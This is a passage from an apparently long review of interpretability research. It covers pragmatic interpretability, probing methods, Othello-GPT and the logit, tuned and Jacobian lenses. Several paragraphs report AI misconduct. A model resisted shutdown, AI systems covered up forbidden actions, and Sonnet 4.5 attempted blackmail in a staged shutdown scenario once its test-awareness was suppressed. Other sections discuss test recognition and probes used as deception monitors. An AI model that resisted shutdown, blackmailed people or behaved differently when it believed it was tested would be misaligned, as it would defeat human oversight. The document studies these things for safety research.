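Their alternative, pragmatic interpretability, is to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. Their main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without identifying a circuit, and SAE features did no better.

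Nanda and colleagues also think they spent much of 2024 improving SAEs on the wrong measures. Reconstruction error fell, but they could not tell what practical use the improvement had. As a practical test, they checked whether classifiers built on SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better, and mostly found that they did not. They still consider SAEs useful for discovery, citing rhyme planning as an example. They want to judge full reverse-engineering by what it achieves on tasks, but do not call for it to stop.

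Anthropic's team followed a year later, for somewhat different reasons. Lindsey gives two that concern the models' behaviour. The first is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's written reasoning may stop being a reliable way to catch misbehaviour. The second is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, which has created demand for investigating what a model was "thinking" at the time.

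The first of these reasons is also relevant to DeepMind's advice to start simple. When Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down, Nanda and colleagues read its written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and confirmed this by rewording the prompt. This approach was quick and convincing, but it depended on the model writing out its reasoning. As models write out less of it, more investigations will need access to their internals, though not necessarily a complete account of them.

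*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that the pragmatic approach may lead researchers to discard work that improves understanding but doesn't yet improve a score. Examining a model's internals takes more resources than prompting or ordinary training, and the approach keeps only the interpretability methods that beat those simpler ones on a task. The objection has some force, since researchers discovered rhyme planning before it had any use. However, DeepMind's proposal allows the task to be predicting something about the model, and an explanation that yields no testable predictions is hard to distinguish from a mistaken one.

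Cammarata makes a more optimistic case for continuing, arguing that the field ended up studying substitutes such as SAEs instead of the networks. If most neurons are understandable, researchers can study networks directly and have AI agents run many experiments. A graph of neurons would need no error terms, and researchers would not have to check whether a substitute used the same mechanism as the network. The graph would still need an account of attention, and self-repair would remain a problem. Ameisen and colleagues also found that neurons did clearly worse than transcoders when they kept only strong activations, although later comparisons with SAE features were more favorable to neurons.

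In continuing work at Anthropic, Turner and colleagues hope to read a network "the way we read a computer program", with one description that holds for every input. They trained a one-layer transformer small enough to split into connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps. They aim to learn to recognise interference so that researchers could delete it and read the remaining connections.

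## Probes: decoding a chosen property

To probe a network, researchers choose a property, such as a word's part of speech, and test whether a simple classifier can recover it from the network's activations. They choose the label in advance, whereas with a sparse autoencoder they have to label the features after training, and those labels may be wrong. Barez and colleagues date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers compiled long lists of the grammatical properties they could recover from language models.

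### From labelled data to held-out accuracy

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect inputs and label each one for the property.
2. Run the network on them and save the activations at one layer.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the activation, leaving the network's own weights fixed.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on examples held out of its training.

A linear probe computes the probability of each label from the activation $h$ as

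$$p(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Each row of the matrix $A$ is a direction in activation space, one per label. The probe measures how far the activation extends along each direction and adds an offset from $b$, and the softmax turns the results into probabilities. With only two labels, a single direction $w$ is enough, and the probe predicts "yes" when $w\cdot h + b$ is positive.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained such a probe on ELMo, a language model from before transformers were widely used. They used about 40,000 sentences in which linguists had labeled every word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. On new sentences, the probe chose the right tag for 97.2 percent of words, so a linear function can recover parts of speech from ELMo's activations. This does not show that ELMo represents them, because the probe may have learned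 the task from its own training data, and ELMo may not use what the probe finds.

### Control tasks

Most words nearly always have the same part-of-speech tag, so a probe could score well by recognising the word from the activation and memorising its usual tag. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang created a control task in which every word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

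| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags but more than 21 points more accurate on the random ones, so the non-linear probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer helped, but dropout, the usual way to constrain such probes, did not.

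Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 percent against 97.2), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. The probe may be more accurate on the first layer because the word itself is easier to identify from that layer.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that knowing a language involves a good deal of memorising, so there is no reason to penalise probes for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) presents a method that obtains labels by prompting the model. The method scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. Performance on a control task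 depends on the activations as well as the probe, since memorising a word's tag requires recognising the word.

A control also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, their average advantage was about 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

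### Information and usable information

Pimentel and colleagues also raised a more basic problem. In information theory, the information that an activation $R$ carries about a property $T$ is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

A network computes its activations from the input alone, so they cannot carry more information about the property than the input does. If every sentence produces different activations, they carry exactly as much, because the sentence could in principle be recovered from them. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much information the sentences themselves carry about the property, which is a fact about language that doesn't depend on the network. On this view there is no reason to prefer simple probes, because the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of that information.

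Their experiments suggest that part of speech is a poor test of what a network adds to fixed word vectors. For English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits, but fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, reduced it to 0.39. In six of the 11 languages studied, BERT's estimated reduction was no larger than fastText's. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on the sentence, BERT's advantage over fastText was at most 12 percent of the total uncertainty.

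Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that this kind of information is the wrong thing to measure. An encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the readable version, but only the readable version is useful to someone without the key. They therefore measure usable information, which depends on a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ of functions, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any function in the family can achieve:

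$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](Y)\big]$$

A layer can increase usable information by putting a property into a form that these functions can decode. Linear functions are a sensible choice for transformers because attention heads and neurons first take weighted sums of the residual stream. Pimentel and colleagues had themselves suggested studying how easily a probe can extract a property, but did not define ease of extraction.

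Conditional probing then asks what a layer adds to a simple baseline. Suppose the word alone settles the tag for 90 words out of 100, and a layer carries only the tags of the other 10. A probe on the layer would do worse than a probe on the words, although the layer carries exactly what the words lack. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the probe the baseline $B$ together with the layer's activation $\phi(X)$, and subtract the performance of a probe that receives only the baseline:

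$$\text{Perf}\big([B;\phi(X)]\big) - \text{Perf}\big([B;\mathbf{0}]\big)$$

In RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, ordinary probing suggested that part-of-speech information fades in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part available from the word itself fades, while the part that depends on context persists.

The baseline also matters for claims about larger models. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) revisited four influential studies that used probes to argue that language models represent geography, the state of a board game, truth and the demographics of their users. It compared their results with what could be predicted from the input text alone. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely accounted for the results behind others.

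### Erasing the property and steering along it

A probe that passes all these tests still shows only that the property is available. To find out whether the model uses it, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021, which erases the property and measures what happens:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, and scale its direction $w$ to length 1.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along this direction: $h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w$.
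3. Train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.
4. Let the model continue from the erased activations, and compare the damage to its predictions with the damage from removing the same number of random directions.

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how important the decoded property was to the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one reason not to infer that a model uses a property from how accurately a probe decodes it.

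Erasure can make a property seem less important to the model than it is, because later layers might still recover the property through a non-linear computation, and other components might compensate for the loss, as they do after ablation. It can also exaggerate the property's importance, because the erased directions may carry other information. If most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, for example, erasing gender could remove part of what the model represents about profession.

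Steering adds a vector instead of removing one:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. If the direction represents politeness and the model uses it, the model's answers should become more polite as $\alpha$ increases. This is more specific than predicting that erasure will do damage.

Steering along an accurate probe's direction does not always work. One reason might be that the direction that best decodes a property can differ from the direction the activation moves when the property changes. Suppose the activation is $(c + n,\; n)$, where $c$ is the property and $n$ is an irrelevant signal. The best linear probe subtracts the second number from the first, which recovers $c$ exactly, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But when $c$ increases naturally, the activation moves along $(1, 0)$. Steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second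 number, which may affect something unrelated. For this reason, researchers often steer with the difference between the average activations of examples with and without the property.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known study to combine probes with interventions uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must enclose at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the enclosed discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, which may have changed several times.

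In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves such as "D3, E3". They gave it no rules or board, only 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent on games with all four openings.

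Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4 percent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 percent for a network with random weights. Non-linear probes misclassified only 1.7 percent at the best layer, but about 26 percent on the random network. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially non-linear way.

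To test whether the model uses this representation, they chose a square and adjusted the activation at the latest move by gradient descent until the probe output a different state for that square. They repeated the adjustment at every later layer, because those layers also read information about the original board. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the edited board with the model's top $N$ predictions, counting both missing and wrongly included moves as errors. The edited model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited model. On boards that no legal game could produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The results on these impossible boards are the strongest evidence, since the model cannot have learned a response to them from its training games.

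*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a non-linear probe might itself have computed the board state. The comparison with a random network makes this less likely, and a later study with linear probes largely settled the matter. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled discs "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent) instead of "black" and "white". Linear probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy with these labels, compared with 75.0 percent for colours.

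The change of labels matters because converting "mine" and "yours" to black and white requires a multiplication. Let $s$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when the product $st$ is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can read $s$ or $t$ from separate directions but cannot multiply them, whereas a non-linear probe can. The earlier probes had therefore done this multiplication themselves, but the model had done most of the computation.

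The linear directions also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding one vector to the residual stream at every layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" vector to empty a square reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. They could also trace part of the computation. Attention heads in the first layer pass on information about which squares players have used, and some heads attend only to one player's moves.

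### Doubts about a single board

Both studies show that the model has an internal state for each square and that changing it changes the moves the model predicts. It is less clear that these states form one coherent board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than it did the whole board, and this became more common towards the end. Editing the board in end games still worked, with 0.112 errors, so the model may use both the board and shortcuts. For example, when few squares are empty, most of them are likely to be legal moves.

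*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report, concludes that the model probably computes the board with many independent local rules. One rule is that if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct its errors. The researchers also found 610 neurons for predicting moves, each of which detects a small group of board patterns that make one particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and such neurons in three of the layers covered 75.2 percent of them.

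Commenters on the report replied that many local rules working in parallel may still amount to an algorithm. A program that updates the board after each move would need up to 60 steps in a row, and the model has only eight layers. It cannot simply update the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is only available in a late layer, with few layers left to change it. A collection of rules may therefore be close to the best this architecture can do. How the model computes the board is also a separate question from whether it represents one.

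Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test instead how a model generalises when it learns a new task. They assign each board a random output of 0 or 1, train the model further on a few examples, and check its outputs for other move sequences. If the model organises games by their boards, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same output, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different ones. Othello models organised games more by which moves are legal next than by the board itself. This is evidence against the idea that the model generally relies on the board to represent the game, but it does not contradict the editing experiments, which concern how the original model chooses moves.

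Other results favour a more unified representation of the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout without supervision with up to 99 percent accuracy. The board features were also very similar across models. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that using a separate probe for each square ignores the distinction between squares and colours as concepts. The study found shared structure among the directions for properties such as "C4 is mine" and "C5 is mine", which could have been unrelated.

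The evidence is strong that Othello-GPT represents the board's squares and uses those representations, but mixed on whether it treats the board as a single object.

### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues rank claims about a network's internals by the kind of causal evidence each claim needs, using three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

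| Level | Finding | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A layer's activations predict whether the model refuses | A classifier can decode refusal from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
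| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model wrongly complied, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal in that case | The same change would work on other prompts |

By this ranking, even high probe accuracy is evidence only of association. Erasure, steering and the Othello edits are interventions. So is distributed alignment search, which looks for directions that act as a variable in a hypothesised algorithm. Joshi and colleagues regard a successful steering vector as a way to control behaviour. To establish that it corresponds to a variable the model computes with, researchers would also need to show that it works on other data, affects little else, and combines with the rest of the computation as expected. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criteria for representation similarly require more than decodable information.

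In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They caution that the proportion depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use only to mean that a probe works.

The distinction between intervention and counterfactual is less sharp in a neural network than in most of science. A researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed and everything else computed as before. This directly shows what the output would have been, although Joshi and colleagues hold that patching lacks the causal model that counterfactual claims require. Counterfactuals about content are harder to test. To test "If the model had not represented the request as harmful, it would have complied," a researcher must already know which change to the activations removes that content and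 nothing else.

### When the data shift

Developers would like to use probes as monitors that run alongside a model and need little compute, so the probes must work on data unlike their training examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and on conversations of several turns. Such inputs are also difficult for language models, so both the activations and the probe's ability to decode them may change.

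A probe's score can fall without the representation getting worse. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies, as in a medical meta-analysis. To weight the studies correctly, the model must infer how much their true effects differ, which the input does not state. Garg probed for the studies' total weight and compared the probe's $R^2$, the share of variation it could predict, with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the $R^2$ achievable from the studies' stated sampling errors alone, and the ceiling is the $R^2$ achievable from the whole input. The last column gives the share of the gap between them that the probe recovered.

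| Data | Probe $R^2$ | Floor | Ceiling | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Shifted | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell by more than a third on the shifted data, mainly because that data revealed less about the total weight. The model's own predictions also got worse. On familiar data, their error was at most 3 percent higher than that of an ideal method that is given how much the true effects differ, but on the shifted data it was 2.1 to 2.6 times the ideal method's error. The model lacked this information, which explains some of the gap, and it may also have made worse use of what it represented. The highest score a probe could reach is harder to estimate for ordinary text, because nobody knows the process that produced the data.

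A shift can also reveal that a probe has been tracking the wrong property. Probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions can detect deception in new situations, scoring 0.96 to 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers probes trained only on cases where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. In these cases the true answer is always the one the task prescribes, so the data cannot show which of the two properties the probe has learned to detect. When a task then prescribes a false answer, a probe that detects the prescribed answer will seem to show that the model no longer represents the true one. Fixing this requires training data in which the true and prescribed answers differ, not more examples of the same kind.

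## Reading internal states as words and sentences

A probe can only detect the property a researcher trained it to detect. A lens turns an activation into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, so the highest-scoring tokens may name something that nobody thought to look for. Other methods have a language model describe the activation in sentences, which can express more than single tokens but can also include made-up details.

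### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's unembedding matrix $W_U$ at an earlier layer $\ell$ instead of after the last one:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. Late layers use nearly the same directions as the output, so the words it returns there usually make sense. In earlier layers a concept may lie along a different direction, and the lens often returns meaningless fragments.

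The tuned lens, from 2023, corrects for this with a linear map for each layer, trained so that the resulting words match the model's final prediction. It predicts the output well even from early layers, but tends to skip the model's intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried both lenses on a prompt whose answer, "red", required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars first. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 percent of the way through the model. The logit lens showed nothing readable before 58 percent, but then showed "Mars" followed by "red". In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's better predictions came almost entirely from a constant that it adds to every activation, so they hardly depended on the input.

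### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a third lens, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates which words an activation makes more likely, rather than learning which outputs tend to follow the activation. Shone and Dunlap later used it to translate the outputs of neurons into words.

Suppose a researcher adds a tiny vector to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The resulting change in the final residual stream at a later position $t'$ is approximately that vector multiplied by a matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian. The J-lens averages this matrix over many prompts and pairs of positions. With $L$ for the last layer and the position in brackets, the formulas are

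$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t \le t'}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h_L^{(t')}}{\partial h_\ell^{(t)}} \qquad\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell)\big)$$

In practice, the steps are as follows:

1. Run the model on a sample of ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens.
2. For each sequence, run one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream to get the derivatives at every layer.
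3. Average the derivatives over positions and sequences. This gives one matrix per layer, which stays the same for every later prompt.
4. Multiply a new activation by its layer's matrix, apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding, and sort the words by score.

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens becomes the logit lens.

The averaging separates what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its effect on one prompt. Suppose that, on a question about legs, strengthening a "spider" direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 and the logit of "eight" by 2. On three prompts about other subjects, it raises the logit of "spider" by 1 and does not change the logit of "eight". "Eight" looks like the better label on the first prompt, but the averages over all four are 1 for "spider" and 0.5 for "eight". With a thousand varied prompts, the average for "eight" would be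 close to zero.

Including later positions matters because models often retrieve information before they need it. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda (2026) gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model already retrieves "basketball", although that is unlikely to be the next word. Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to including later positions. The J-lens also has an advantage over the tuned lens, because the tuned lens's trained map picks up everything that usually accompanies a concept, including conclusions the model has not reached yet. The J-lens avoids this by using a derivative, which describes a change too small to trigger further processing.

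Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found this concept most reliably on all six sets, though it was only slightly ahead of the logit lens on two. The tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's next token, and the J-lens was the worst. So a lens that predicts the output well may not be good at revealing the steps that lead to it.

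Each token has its own J-lens direction, a row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so any activation is some combination of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are a sum of a few J-lens directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such sum. It never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in activations. The words corresponding to these directions were meaningful from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model. After that, they only indicated the next token.

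### Swapping one word for another

A readable list of words does not show that the model uses them. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged two concepts inside the activation. If the columns of $V$ are the directions of the two words, the activation's coordinates along them are $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and the swap is

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two coordinates. If "spider" has a coordinate of 5 and "ant" has 1, they become 1 and 5. Everything at right angles to both directions stays the same.

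In one experiment, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". They then repeated the swap for 14 categories, using concept directions obtained without the J-lens and splitting each direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but swapping it put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 percent of trials, and in none when they prevented that swap from changing the J-space at later layers.

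The same method works on steps that the model never writes down. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate word produced the answer that fit the replacement 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

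Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider" for "ant", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, "8" for "6", by about 17 percent of the model's depth. This suggests that a later step looks up the number of legs. If the "spider" direction itself contained some "8", so that swapping it merely inserted the answer, both swaps should work at the same depth.

Several later steps can also use the same word. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about the country's capital, language and continent together. However, across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't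 match the number words.

### Holding a concept in mind

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange", along with words such as "imagine" and "thoughts". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Neither task was evident in the copied sentence.

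It is less clear how much control this demonstrates, because mentioning the concept or the calculation in the prompt put the target word at the top of the lens output almost as often as an instruction to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about it made little difference, although saying that it was irrelevant to the task reduced its presence. The arithmetic is still informative because "nine" is an intermediate result that the prompt doesn't contain.

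A word in the lens may also differ from what the model represents about the text. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens, but the output of a probe for the programming language, with the probe's J-space component removed, hardly changed. Real Python code did change the probe's output. The model evidently still represented the code as JavaScript while "Python" was active as something to imagine, so a researcher cannot tell from the word alone whether it describes the actual text or something imagined.

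### What fails without the J-space

Changing a word in the J-space affects only some of the ways the model uses its knowledge of a text, which suggests that not all of that knowledge lies there. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
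| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all of these tasks, so its presence did not show that the model was using it. The model can also use information that does not appear in the lens. When it had to continue a text with lines of about equal length, it broke the line in the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for the length of a line, it answered "46" and numbers did appear. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not change where the model broke lines.

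Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to output next. With the heaviest version of this removal, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, judging grammar, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. But it became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, probably because it could keep the intermediate results in the text.

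Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the abilities lost when the J-space is removed as higher-order thinking and lists recalling simple facts among those that survive. But the tasks that suffered included answering trivia questions without multiple-choice options and translation, which a fluent model might be expected to do automatically. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that do not need the J-space, but then automatic tasks survive its removal by definition. They acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need it.

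Removing selected words can also change a model's behavior. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed these and related words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent. Nanda points out that the intervention may work by preventing the model from writing such words. This would affect its later decisions whether or not the J-space holds an unspoken belief about the test.

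### The invited reviews

Gurnee and colleagues interpret their results through global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to this theory, many specialised brain processes work separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that they can all read. The researchers claim that the J-space performs some of the same functions as this workspace, but they do not claim that Claude has experiences.

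In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed the best-known version of global workspace theory, found many parallels with the theory but said the original paper had not fully demonstrated "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of one item into the workspace. In response, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model mixtures of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, while layers from about 38 percent of the way through the model mostly settled on one country. The part of the activation outside the J-space also settled, though somewhat later and less sharply, so ignition is not unique to the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items in human working memory. But many of the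 25 are related words for a single idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

Nanda asks whether models have a kind of working memory, a shared set of directions for intermediate results, and leaves aside the comparison with the brain. The evidence persuaded him that they do, especially the swaps in multi-step problems and the order in which arithmetic results appeared. For $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, for example, "21", "42" and "49" reached the top of the lens's ranking at successively later layers in Opus 4.5. He regards the J-lens as an approximation to this memory that misses some concepts and gives false positives, so he recommends it more for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

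### Replications on open models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to compute the lens. Computing it with four prompts for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model took about an hour on eight H200 chips. The replication was not perfect. On some of the two-step prompts Nanda looked at, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, as one would expect if the intermediate concept's direction already contained some of the answer.

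The same group found words that seem to describe what the model is doing. In *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens*, "gcd", for greatest common divisor, appears while Qwen works out the least common multiple of 27 and 90. One way to find that multiple is to divide the product of the two numbers, 2,430, by their greatest common divisor, 9, which gives 270. When the researchers replaced 9 with 3 inside the model, it answered 810, which is 2,430 divided by 3. This evidence is unusually specific because that wrong answer would make little sense if the model were using another method.

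A forum post titled *J-lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2. On one measure, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers, whether it was computed from 30 or 150 sequences. In the first two layers, it ranked more than 10,000 tokens above the correct answer. This is partly expected, since the J-lens also predicts outputs poorly in Claude, but the post reports that it also did worse than the logit lens on the task where it should, in theory, do better. Small models may have little of the structure that the lens is meant to find. Gurnee and colleagues studied large models and do not know how the J-space depends on model size. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* provides ready-made lenses for 36 open models and warns that swaps in the smaller ones easily overshoot.

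### The R-lens and the J++ lens

The J-lens produces mostly noise in the first third of a model. Either these layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the derivatives become unreliable over so many layers. *R-lens* (2026) tests the second possibility by changing the backward pass. It uses the rules for normalisation and products from the attribution method RelP, but leaves attention unchanged in ordinary dense models. The rest of the procedure is the same.

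The resulting lens often finds concepts in much earlier layers than the J-lens does. At "Jordan", it shows "basketball" at layer 4 instead of layer 20, and at "sushi", it shows "Japan" at layer 2 instead of layer 14. On 30 two-step questions, removing the new lens's direction for the intermediate concept usually reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction. The new lens had no advantage in the smallest models tested. The early layers therefore contain more than the J-lens showed, although the early-layer examples are all associations with the word the model is reading, not the results of several steps of reasoning.

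In October 2026, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey described a further version of the J-lens, the J++ lens, in an update from Anthropic. The J-lens gives equal weight to every position in its sample, including some with very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out words that appear for no good reason. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the J-lens.

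### What a list of words cannot express

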